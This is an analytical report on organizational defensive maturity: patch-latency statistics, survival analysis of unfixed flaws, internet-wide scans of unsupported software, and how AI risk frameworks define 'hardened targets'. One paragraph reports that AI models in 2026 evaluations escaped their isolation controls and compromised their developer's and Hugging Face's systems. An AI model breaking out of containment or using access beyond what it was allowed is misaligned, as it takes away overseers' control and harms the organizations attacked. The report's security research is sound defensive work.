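# How well defended are real organizations? Measuring the distribution of defensive maturity

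## What does it mean for an organization to be a hard target?

Defensive maturity is how completely and reliably an organization carries out the practices that prevent, detect and contain intrusions into its computer systems. It varies widely. A large bank employs security staff who watch its network at all hours, while a dental practice may depend on a contractor who installed the server years ago and comes back when it breaks. Both connect to the internet and keep records that a criminal could sell or hold to ransom. Most organizations fall somewhere between the two, and how many are near the weak end is an empirical question. Anyone who predicts what attackers could do with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) has to assume an answer.

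### The steps of an intrusion

An intrusion typically has three steps. First, the attacker gains initial access to one machine or one user's account. The attacker then moves through the network, exploring it, collecting passwords, gaining administrator privileges and passing from machine to machine until they can reach something valuable. Finally, they do the harm, which may be copying customer records, encrypting files and demanding a ransom, or stopping a production line. Defenders can interrupt an intrusion at any step, so a firm that fails to keep an intruder off one laptop may still detect them before they do serious damage.

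Attackers often gain initial access through a flaw, which is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its designers did not intend. Each publicly catalogued flaw has an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. An exploit is the code or series of actions that takes advantage of a flaw. A patch is the vendor's fix, and it protects only the machines it is installed on. A large company may therefore need to patch thousands of machines for a single CVE. Security staff call each occurrence of a flaw on a machine a vulnerability instance.

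A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed, so defenders have no patch to install. Finding one and building a reliable exploit for it has traditionally taken rare skill. A known-flaw attack exploits a published flaw, usually one with a patch, and succeeds only against organizations that have not installed the patch. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and corrected versions of the program to find the flaw. The US cyber agency CISA keeps a catalog of the CVEs that attackers have used, called known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs).

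Other intruders log in with stolen credentials instead of exploiting a software flaw. These are usually a username and password that an employee typed into a fake login page, that malware copied from a home computer, or that the employee reused on another site that was later breached. Patching doesn't prevent this kind of intrusion, but multifactor authentication can, because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. However, a convincing fake page can collect the code along with the password.

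### Hardness depends on the attacker and the goal

Hardness is the skill, time and money that a given attacker needs to reach a given goal inside a target, so the word has no definite meaning until both the attacker and the goal are specified. A regional hospital might install patches promptly and require multifactor authentication, but let every machine on its internal network communicate with every other. A criminal with a purchased list of old passwords will probably get nowhere. An intelligence service with a zero-day in the hospital's remote-access software will get in and then move through the network with almost no difficulty. Hardness also depends on the goal. Reading a receptionist's email takes one account, but destroying every patient record beyond recovery also requires control of the backups. If the hospital keeps a copy offline, even the intelligence service may fail.

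Attackers also differ in how much they care which organization they attack. A ransomware gang that will take any victim who pays can try ten thousand organizations and extort the few it manages to breach, so it only needs enough soft targets to exist somewhere. A spy who wants one contractor's drawings cannot switch to a softer target.

How hard a target is can change when a new kind of attacker arrives, even if the target itself stays the same. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal security evaluations in 2026, the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company is much like the dental practice. The incident is evidence about how hard they are for capable AI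 agents to attack, but it does not show how either would have fared against the criminal with the password list.

### Maturity, exposure and outcome

Discussions of how well organizations defend themselves often conflate maturity, exposure, and outcomes. Maturity concerns what the organization does, such as whether it keeps a list of its machines, how reliably it installs patches, and whether it has ever rehearsed restoring its files. An exposure is a weakness that an attacker could reach, typically from the internet. The outcome is whether someone broke in and what it cost.

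An organization's defensive maturity, exposure and breach record can easily diverge. A bakery with one router and a till may have almost no security practices, yet offer an attacker very little to target. A well-run manufacturer with fifty thousand internet-facing machines is far more mature but has more exposures, because some of those machines will be unpatched on any given day. Breaches also depend on luck and on which targets attackers choose. A badly exposed firm may go years without recording a breach because nobody attacked it, or because it didn't notice that its data had been stolen. A mature firm may record more breaches than a careless one because it has the means to detect them.

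The distinction also affects what a remedy can achieve. OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls, and underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems that have persisted for decades. Vendors are largely responsible for insecure software, which exposes mature and immature organizations alike. The other problems depend mostly on what each organization does, so better products would leave many of them in place.

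Researchers have five main kinds of instrument, and no single one captures maturity, exposure and outcome together.

- Internal scanners are programs that an organization runs on its own network to list the flaws on each machine, so their data cover only organizations that use a scanner.
- External scans send requests to addresses across the internet and record what answers, which reaches nearly every kind of organization but only from the outside.
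- Surveys and audits establish which practices an organization has, on its own word or on an inspector's.
- Breach records, which insurers, regulators and investigators compile, count outcomes, provided that someone discovered the breach and reported it.
- In deliberate tests, people or AI agents attack a network with its owner's permission, which comes closest to measuring hardness itself but covers few organizations.

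### What one counts changes the answer

Even with perfect information, a researcher's figure for the share of soft targets would depend on the unit counted. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and a firm counts as soft if a criminal with purchased tools could break in and encrypt its files for less than $1,000.

| | Small | Medium | Large | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
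| Machines per firm | 20 | 300 | 5,500 | |
| Machines in total | 18,000 | 27,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly output per firm | $1 million | $20 million | $730 million | |
| Yearly output in total | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Soft firms | 540 (60%) | 27 (30%) | 1 (10%) | 568 |

In this population, 57% of firms are soft, but they own 24% of the machines (24,400 of 100,000) and produce 18% of the output ($1.81 billion of $10 billion). The output share is fragile because a single large firm accounts for much of it. If one more large firm turned out to be soft, the output share would rise from 18% to 25%, while the share of firms would barely change.

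In that example, small firms are weak by assumption, but a different definition can make large firms the weak ones. Suppose every firm is equally careful, one machine in a hundred has a weakness an attacker can reach, and a firm counts as soft if it has at least one such machine. If the weaknesses occur independently, the probability that a firm with *n* machines is soft is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 18% for a small firm, 95% for a medium one and practically 100% for a large one.

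| Share of the population that is soft | Cheap to break into and encrypt | At least one weak machine |
|---|---|---|
| By number of firms | 57% | 26% |
| By machines the firms own | 24% | 84% |
| By output | 18% | 92% |

The right-hand column measures exposure and gives little indication of what an attacker could do after compromising the first machine. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, since the same overworked administrator tends to leave the same gap on many machines. Even so, the calculation explains how two surveys can both be right when one finds that small firms are the problem and the other finds that nearly every large company is vulnerable.

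The right weighting depends on the question. Counting every firm equally is useful for estimating how many victims a ransomware gang could find, and weighting by number of machines is useful for assessing the risk of criminals taking over computers in bulk. Weighting by output is a better guide to economic damage, but it undervalues a small water utility that a whole town depends on, or a small supplier whose staff can log in to a much larger customer's network.

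### "Reasonably hardened targets"

The definition of a hard target matters in practice because AI developers use the word "hardened" in deciding how to handle their own models. Several developers publish risk frameworks, documents that name dangerous capabilities and commit the company to safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting, with little human work, flaws that matter in real attacks. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry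 out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. At Critical, the requirement extends to development.

Both phrases recur in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that OpenAI (2026) issued in May to explain how it meets California's and the European Union's rules. The framework has three tiers for cyber offense. Tier 1 includes material help with attacks that use "known attack methodologies". Tier 2 repeats the High wording and adds that the help substantially increases the capabilities of "small organizations", which in context seems to mean small groups of attackers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording. The accompanying examples describe what the model can do but include almost nothing about what makes a target reasonably hardened.

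The wording dates from April 2025 and may change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would evolve the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restated the Critical definition unchanged on 1 September. OpenAI was still applying the Critical threshold on 17 November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that both new models meet it, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

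These ratings are weaker evidence about organizations than the phrases suggest. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but a model can qualify for High by finding useful flaws, without ever having broken into a reasonably hardened organization. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

The evidence for Critical is more concrete, but it concerns software. OpenAI describes expert-led tests in which its model Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser, so that opening a file in the browser ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. "Hardened" here means that the product's makers built it to resist attack. A firm may run that browser and still have an administrator whose password is for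 sale. Conversely, a zero-day in a common browser makes initial access easier at every organization that uses the browser, however diligently it patches, but does not weaken the defences against later steps.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closer to specifying a hard organization. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no deliberate way in. Both Astra models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. This result covers only one network, so it doesn't show whether 5% or 50% of real firms have defences as good.

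That proportion matters most for modest automated uplift, meaning automation that makes attacks by known methods cheaper, faster and more numerous without supplying new zero-days or elite skill. In the example of 1,000 invented firms, the criminal will spend up to $1,000 on each. If automation halves the cost of every attack, the criminal can also reach firms that previously cost between $1,000 and $2,000 to attack. If 200 small firms lie in that band, the soft share rises from 57% to 77% of firms, but only from 18% to 20% of output. If the band holds two large firms instead, the share of firms stays at 57% and the share of output rises to 33%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the two cases would differ greatly in how close they come to that threshold. A model that automates attacks on "reasonably hardened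 targets" could produce either case, depending on which firms lie in the band.

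## How long do known flaws stay open?

Attackers who automate known methods gain most where organizations leave published flaws unpatched. Patch latency, the time an organization takes to fix a known flaw, is therefore a natural first measure of how many easy targets exist. Published medians range from nine days to almost two years, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measure latency.

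### Starting and stopping the clock

A researcher can measure how long a flaw stays open from the day someone publishes it, the day the vendor releases a patch, the day CISA adds it to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), or the day a scanner first finds it on a machine. Counting from publication shows how long attackers had the information they needed, while counting from detection shows how fast staff worked once they could have known about the flaw. Counting from detection makes an organization that rarely scans look faster than it is, because the flaw may have been on the machine for months before the first scan.

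The choice of when to start counting can change a result by months. In *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners, describes a flaw in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files. Working exploits were circulating 110 days before the flaw was publicly disclosed, and organizations took an average of 137 more days to fix it. Attackers therefore had an average of 247 days to use the flaw, but counting from disclosure gives only 137.

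Researchers also need a rule for when a flaw counts as fixed. A scanner inside the network can check which version of a program each machine runs. A scanner outside can only detect that the flaw is no longer visible, which also happens when someone switches the machine off or puts it behind a firewall. The result also depends on whether researchers count vulnerability instances or CVEs. If 500 laptops share a flaw and staff patch 499 of them, they have fixed 99.8% of the instances but have not fully fixed the CVE.

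### Counting the flaws that nobody has fixed

Suppose a scanner finds the same flaw on ten machines on the same day, and the study ends 90 days later. Staff fix five machines, on days 2, 5, 9, 30 and 70, and never fix the other five. The median time to fix among the five fixed machines is 9 days, but seven of the ten machines are still vulnerable at the end of day 9, and it takes until day 70 to fix half of the ten.

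Statisticians call the five open cases censored because the study shows that each lasted more than 90 days, but not how much longer. Leaving them out lowers the median, most of all for the worst performers, who have the most open flaws. An organization that patched one machine on day 2 and never patched the other nine would report a median of two days.

Survival analysis includes flaws that are still open when the study ends. The survival curve S(t) is the share of flaws still open t days after the clock starts. In the example, it falls to 70% on day 9 and 50% on day 70, then stays flat. The half-life is the time the curve takes to reach 50%, here 70 days. If the curve never reaches 50%, the half-life is longer than the study and its exact value is unknown.

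Real scanners find flaws on different dates, so researchers can follow some for a year and others for only a week. The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over every fix time tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of flaws that staff fix at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number open and under observation just before it. Suppose the scanner in the example had found two of the five neglected machines only 20 days before the study ended. They count towards nᵢ for the first three fixes and then drop out, leaving five machines under observation. The fix on day 30 lowers the curve from 70% to 70% × 4/5 = 56%, and the fix on day 70 lowers it to 56% × 3/4 = 42%. The calculation assumes that staff would have fixed the two machines found late at the same rate as the others. That assumption fails if machines drop out because a careless owner stopped scanning them.

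### Desktop software before 2015

In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues applied survival analysis to 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Word and Adobe Reader. Their data covered five years and 8.4 million computers whose owners had agreed to share records with the antivirus company Symantec.

Vendors responded quickly, and patching began within a week of disclosure for 77% of the flaws. Users took much longer. The median time for half of the vulnerable computers to get the patch was 45 days. The median share of vulnerable computers that had the patch when an exploit appeared was at most 14%. All but one of the exploits used in real attacks appeared while more than half of the computers were still vulnerable.

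User behaviour and software design both affected patching. Half of security analysts' vulnerable computers were patched within 18 days, and half of software developers' within 24. Chrome, which updated itself, was the only program whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of its groups of flaws. Some patched computers became vulnerable again when another product installed an old copy of the same program, which a simple survival curve cannot represent.

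These results are a decade old and cover desktop programs, not the servers and network equipment through which attackers often enter companies.

### What Verizon measured in 2025

The largest recent body of evidence comes from the telecommunications company Verizon, which pools data from security firms every year. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses scanner records from more than 13,000 organizations and counts each known exploited vulnerability (KEV) in each organization as one case.

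| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KEVs fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| KEVs partly fixed | 50% | 58% |
| KEVs untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| KEVs in the median organization | 11 | 16 |

The 43-day median covers only cases that were "fully fixed", meaning that the organization patched every affected machine. It therefore leaves out unfinished cases, as the 9 days did in the example of ten machines. Organizations had fully fixed only about a quarter of their KEVs by the end of the year. Some of the rest had been found recently, but unless most of them had, the half-life for a full fix is far longer than 43 days.

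Verizon's second analysis follows individual vulnerability instances, using more than a billion records from Qualys. It counts time from the day CISA lists the flaw, and each reporting year runs from November to October.

| Share of KEV instances still open | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Day 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
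| Day 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Day 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The 2022 column is hard to compare with the others because CISA had just launched the catalog. Organizations improved at every milestone from 2023 to 2024, but lost most of those gains in 2025.

Interpolating between day 7 and day 28 gives a half-life of roughly 17 days for 2025, but patching slows after that. With 35% of instances still open after 28 days, a constant rate would leave about one in a million open after a year. The actual share was 9%, or some 47 million instances. Between day 280 and day 364 it fell only from 9.7% to 9.0%, a pace at which halving the remainder would take more than two years. Organizations fix most instances within weeks and seem to give up on the rest.

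A 9% tail of unfixed instances can be consistent with a finding that organizations fully fixed only 26% of their KEVs, because one missed machine prevents a full fix and may be all an attacker needs. If staff fix each machine with probability 0.91, independently of the others, the chance that they fix all 14 machines sharing a flaw is 0.91¹⁴, or 27%. The match is only illustrative, since real failures cluster and the two analyses use different sets of organizations.

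Qualys also reports a median of nine days from detection to closure, unchanged between 2024 and 2025. This median also excludes instances that are still open, but organizations closed 91% of instances, so including the rest would change it only slightly. The average is more misleading because it fell from 32.0 days to 23.6 while the number of open instances it excludes rose from 10.7 million to 47.1 million.

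### Did volume outrun the capacity to patch?

Verizon attributes the setback mainly to volume, arguing that organizations can process only so many patches and faced more than they could handle in 2025. The number of instances in the Qualys records rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, while the number of organizations changed little. Over the same period, the share still open a week after detection stayed between 58% and 64%, despite three more years of investment in tools and procedures. Verizon suggests this may reflect a limit on how fast organizations can patch, which it calls a "speed of light".

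The figures for whole organizations are what one would expect if a typical organization could finish about four KEVs a year, however many it had. In 2024 the median organization had 11 KEVs, and 38% of 11 is 4.2. In 2025 it had 16, and 26% of 16 is also 4.2. This is only a rough indication, because it multiplies a median by a pooled percentage.

The instance records fit the hypothesis less well. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of instances more than doubled, from 120.8 million to 295.8 million, but the share still open at day 28 fell from 35% to 27%. Organizations already working at capacity could not have done that. Their output kept growing in 2025, when they closed 68% more instances than the year before while volume rose 78%, so any limit on their output has been rising.

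Instances are also a poor unit of work, because one automatic browser update can close ten thousand of them overnight, while a single firewall may need a planned outage and an engineer on site. A change in the mix of flaws could therefore slow the average even if every team worked as before. This may be happening. In *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's notes that makers of firewalls and remote-access equipment appear more often among newly listed KEVs.

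Part of the decline also comes from measuring from the day CISA lists a flaw. Organizations had fixed 17% of instances before listing in 2024 but only 12% in 2025, even though the number fixed rose from 48.9 million to 63.7 million. That share depends partly on how soon after the patch CISA lists a flaw, which is unrelated to defenders' capacity. Between 2024 and 2025, the share still open at day 7 rose by eight percentage points when Qualys counted from listing, but by only two when it counted from detection. Much of the first-week deterioration therefore seems to reflect when scanners found the flaws rather than how fast staff then repaired them. This does not explain all of the decline, because among instances still open on listing day, the share open four weeks later rose from 34% to 41%, calculated from Qualys' counts.

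*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, argues that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap and that organizations need automated remediation. Qualys sells automated remediation, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The records show that workloads grew and completion rates fell, but they do not establish that the growth caused the fall. A stronger test would compare organizations whose workload jumped with similar ones whose workload did not.

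This year may be a harder test. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security updates in three consecutive monthly releases, as AI tools sped up the discovery of flaws. If capacity is the main limit on patching, the survival curve for 2026 should be clearly worse than 2025's.

### Why the medians are 43, 87 and 174 days

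Researchers who scan organizations from outside report much longer delays. Moody's examined about 9,500 organizations whose debt it rates, using scans by its affiliate Bitsight. Half of KEVs had disappeared from the scans 87 days after Bitsight first saw them. The median was 59 days for KEVs used in ransomware attacks and 107 days for flaws outside the catalog. Two years earlier, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) had reported medians of 174 days for KEVs and 621 days for other flaws, based on Bitsight's scans of 1.4 million organizations.

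| | Verizon | Moody’s | Edwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for KEVs | 43 days | 87 days | 174 days |
| Organizations | Over 13,000 that scan their own networks | About 9,500 with rated debt | 1.4 million of all kinds |
| Scanner's position | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Flaws included | Any KEV that a scanner found | Flaws first seen in the past two years | Flaws seen in 2023, some very old |
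| What counts as fixed | Every affected machine patched | Out of view for 15 days | No longer seen |
| Flaws still open | Left out | Counted | Counted |

Verizon measures the delay until the last machine is fixed, which makes it longer. But it also leaves out every KEV that was never fully fixed, which probably shortens the delay by more, since only 26% were fully fixed. The organizations in Verizon's data also run a vulnerability scanner, which many others don't.

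Internal scanners cover thousands of laptops, which often update automatically, while external scanners find mainly servers and network equipment. Qualys looked at 52 prominent KEVs and found that median fix times for laptops and desktop software were consistently under 14 days. The median was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE network software and 125 days for one in Oracle's WebLogic server software. Laptops dominate internal averages, so external figures are a better guide to what an attacker could reach from the internet, though they miss flaws that can be exploited only from inside the network.

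The age of the flaws explains much of the gap between Moody's and Edwards. If a patch came out in 2014 and the flaw is still present in 2023, the system's owner has had nine years to fix it and is unlikely to do so next month. Edwards includes such old flaws, notably Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. Bitsight could not detect one 2020 flaw in Microsoft's email server until September 2023, so its measurement of that flaw began almost three years late, when the servers that still had it were mostly neglected ones. Moody's excludes anything first seen more than two years ago. This difference may also be why flaws outside the catalog took 3.6 times as long to fix as KEVs in Edwards' data but only 1.2 times as long in Moody's.

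The populations also differ. Edwards found that organizations with more employees fixed KEVs faster, and companies with rated debt tend to be large. However, Moody's found no clear relationship within its sample between speed and the number of internet-facing machines. Organizations may have become somewhat faster between 2023 and 2025, but the drop from 174 days to 87 doesn't show by how much.

The starting point of the count is easily lost when others repeat these figures. Poireault describes the 87 days as time since disclosure, but in its April report Moody's counts from first detection, which can come days or weeks later. He also notes that the figures Moody's republished in October still use data from February 2026, and that Moody's cautioned they may have changed since.

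Another statistic is the age of the flaws that are open today. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports on 1,293 customers of Detectify, a company that tests internet-facing systems. Of their open serious flaws, 86% in the United States, 92% in the United Kingdom and 97% in the Nordic countries were more than 90 days old. As Zorz points out, a snapshot does not measure how fast flaws are fixed. A firm that fixes most of its flaws quickly can still have mostly old ones open. If a firm acquires ten flaws a week, fixes nine of them within the week and never fixes the tenth, then after three years it has 156 leftover flaws and nine fresh ones, and about 87% of the total is more than 90 days old.

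Detectify's closure rates are more informative. No sector had resolved half of its serious flaws within 90 days of detection. Consumer-goods companies had resolved 46%, technology companies 37%, financial firms 31%, manufacturers 24% and public bodies 8%.

A short median time to fix flaws is weak protection. Moody's found no clear relationship between how quickly a sector fixes flaws on average and how many of its organizations suffered breaches, and suggests that the few flaws left open for a long time cause most of the damage.

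### What causes the delay

Scanner data show that a flaw is open but not why. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examines the reasons for delays at an Australian state health agency and the multinational contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. The study draws on records from October 2016 to May 2021 of the meetings where patching decisions were made, and on direct observation of 66 meetings.

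The agency's normal schedule was already slow, allowing up to 28 days to patch a flaw. Staff had two days to obtain a patch, until the end of the first week to assess it, until the end of the second to test it, and until the end of the fourth to install it. Only high-risk patches had a faster schedule, of 48 hours. If such schedules are common, policy mostly explains the large share of flaws still open after a week.

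Of 232 completed tasks, 132 overran the schedule. The researchers found 417 causes of delay, usually several per task, and sorted them into nine types. The most common were poor coordination (25%) and people failing to supply information that others needed (17%). Installation accounted for 54% of the delays. Delays in testing and the initial assessment were the longest, averaging 3.6 months.

The individual problems were mundane. On one server, the patching slot coincided with a full backup, which slowed both. The team proposed a different time in May 2019 and was still waiting for the business side to reply five weeks later. A freeze on system changes ran from mid-November to early December, and staff had to redo the schedule by hand. Some patches needed several restarts and did not fit the usual four-hour window, but hospitals were reluctant to approve a longer one. After one round of patching,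 printers stopped working. Old software was a recurring obstacle because critical medical services depended on it and replacing it was expensive and risky.

Staff shortages are only one of many causes on the list. The "capacity" in Verizon's hypothesis may therefore consist largely of approvals and permitted downtime, which hiring more technicians would do little to expand. Meeting records capture what people had to discuss, which probably inflates the share of coordination problems. The study also covers a single partnership and leaves out unfinished tasks because they had no end date, so the most persistent delays are missing.

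More recent accounts from other sectors are similar, though they rest on expert opinion rather than counted cases. Moody's cites US government guidance on industrial control systems, where an update can interrupt production and must wait for a maintenance period, and older equipment may have no update available. Detectify's chief executive told Zorz that a public body's security team may know exactly what to change, but another department may own the system or the change may require a new procurement. Organizations also delay some fixes deliberately, because the machine is due for retirement or is protected in another way.

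Weaknesses that can be fixed without testing or restarts can last just as long, so testing and restarts cannot be the whole explanation. Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of companies that supply other organizations. Half of the problems with multifactor authentication were resolved within a month, but resolving half of the findings on weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months. Anyone with the authority and time to change a setting can correct those without a vendor patch.

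## What can scans of the whole internet show?

Internet-wide scans don't require anyone's cooperation, so they also cover organizations that never scan their own networks. They find millions of machines running old software, but an old version number at an address is not enough to conclude that an organization is easy to break into.

### How a scan works

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses. Each can offer services on some 65,000 numbered ports. Websites usually use ports 80 and 443, and SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote servers, usually uses port 22. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) and *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) describe much the same scanning procedure.

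1. The scanner sends a small packet to a chosen port at every address. It is the packet that opens any ordinary connection, and a machine with a program listening on that port acknowledges it.
2. Where a machine responds, the scanner completes the connection and works out what kind of program is there. The port number is a poor guide, since fewer than 3% of web services use port 80.
3. The scanner records the banner, a line of text that many programs send when a connection opens. The banner "SSH-2.0-OpenSSH_7.6p1 Ubuntu-4ubuntu0.3" gives the program (OpenSSH), its version (7.6p1) and the patch level supplied by Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system.
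4. To judge whether the machine is vulnerable, the scanner either looks up which CVEs affect that version or sends a harmless test request that vulnerable and patched machines handle differently. Researchers call these banner-based and payload-based detection.
5. Someone who wants to know about organizations then has to find out who is responsible for the machine at each address.

ZMap, a program released in 2013, made the first step fast enough for a university team to survey every IPv4 address, though it missed about 3% of responsive services. Most people now query a company's stored results instead of running their own scans. Shodan, launched in 2009, is a search engine for connected devices. Censys began in 2015 as an academic project and is now a company. It sends 26.5 million probes a second and covers about 100 of the busiest ports daily, but a full pass over every port takes nine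 months. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans all of IPv4 every day and reports what it finds to the people responsible for each network.

### Following one flaw across the internet

Scans are most informative when a flaw becomes public on a known date and researchers can follow the whole population from then on. An early case was Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory by sending a malformed "heartbeat", a message that checks whether a connection is still alive. Researchers scanned IPv4 with empty heartbeats, which patched servers discard and vulnerable ones answer, so they could count vulnerable servers without taking any data from them. Every owner had learned of the flaw at about the same time, so repeated scans could trace a survival curve for servers in general.

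West and Moore's *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns* uses near-weekly Censys snapshots from October 2015 to December 2019 to follow OpenSSH on servers running Ubuntu. One flaw from that period, CVE-2016-10009, makes it possible to separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of a convenient patch, which Heartbleed does not. OpenSSH's developers fixed the flaw in December 2016, and it was officially published in January 2017. Ubuntu did not supply the fix for its older versions until January 2018, 383 days after publication.

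During that year, the number of vulnerable servers kept rising. Once Ubuntu released its patch, more than a million machines received it quickly, and the rest followed at a slow, steady rate over months and years. The plots for the other flaws in the study show a similar pattern wherever Ubuntu issued a patch. Most owners evidently install only the fixes their operating system delivers, so an organization's apparent diligence is partly due to its supplier.

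A larger test began in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The flaws can let an attacker run commands on a server. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, and Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows the patching hour by hour, using the version each server reports. PHP's developers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5 but none for 8.1 and older, so anyone running those older versions must upgrade or rely on a third-party patch.

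The tracker counts affected versions, which are not always easy to exploit. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Attackers eventually succeeded in at least one case, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes no widespread break-ins.

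### Millions of machines run unsupported software

Software reaches its end of life when its maker stops issuing security fixes. Any flaw found after that stays open unless someone else supplies a patch. *The Last of the Apaches* (Arakas, Pallis and colleagues, 2026) used Censys data to count end-of-life software on 44.3 million internet-facing hosts, each running at least one of six common server programs. In January 2026, at least 6 million of these hosts (14%) ran an end-of-life version.

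| Program | What it does | Unsupported hosts | Share of that program's hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | Web server | 3,563,956 | 17.3% |
| PHP | Web programming language | 1,969,278 | 60.9% |
| Apache | Web server | 543,086 | 5.4% |
| MariaDB | Database | 202,402 | 17.1% |
| MySQL | Database | 31,000 | 1.3% |
| Squid | Web cache | 3,033 | 0.1% |

The total number of unsupported hosts is probably too low. Arakas and colleagues counted a host as supported if it did not show its version. They later found that they had also missed about 3 million hosts because their reference list lacked several unsupported Nginx versions. Adding those would bring the total to as many as 9 million, a fifth of the sample.

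Unsupported software does not always have a serious known flaw. All of the unsupported Apache hosts matched at least one CVE rated high or critical, but only 4.5% of the unsupported PHP hosts did. Nine months later, a serious flaw called PHP2Shell appeared, with no official fix for those old PHP versions. The count of unsupported machines is therefore most useful as a measure of how many could be left without an official fix when the next serious flaw appears.

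That number is falling slowly, if at all. Unsupported Nginx hosts fell from 4.27 million in October 2024 to 3.56 million in January 2026, and unsupported PHP hosts fell from 2.48 million to 1.97 million, but both rose slightly in the last four months of that period as more versions passed their end-of-support dates. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the oldest software versions in Censys' scans barely changed, while exposed AI infrastructure grew 63% in nine months.

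Arakas and colleagues see a divide between richer and poorer countries, but their figures only partly fit it. In September 2025 the unsupported share was 6.5% in France, 14.0% in the United Kingdom and 15.4% in the United States, compared with 27.8% in Russia and 28.6% in China. Germany's share was 25.2%, much closer to Russia's than to France's.

That study does not cover Microsoft's web server, IIS. Shadowserver's *Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans* (2026) reports more than 511,000 IIS servers past the end of normal support on 23 March. More than 227,000 of them were also too old for the extended updates that Microsoft sells for up to three years after that point. The other 284,000 or so could still have received updates in March if their owners had paid, which a scan cannot detect. Most of these were presumably running Windows Server 2012, based on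 the support dates in VPN Central's *Over 511,000 outdated Microsoft IIS servers are still online*. Paid updates for that version ended on 13 October 2026.

Counts for a single flaw tend to be much smaller. According to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, nearly 10,000 servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, were exposed to the internet in July 2026, and just over 800 of them lacked patches for two flaws that attackers were using. Shadowserver also found that in early November more than 1,000 servers running GitLab, which stores companies' source code, were still open to a flaw under attack. Not all exposed machines are vulnerable, though news reports often quote their number as if they were. Shadowserver (2026) reported about 2,000 exposed installations of FortiClient EMS, a security-management product, but added that it had not assessed whether they were vulnerable.

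### Old version numbers can hide new patches

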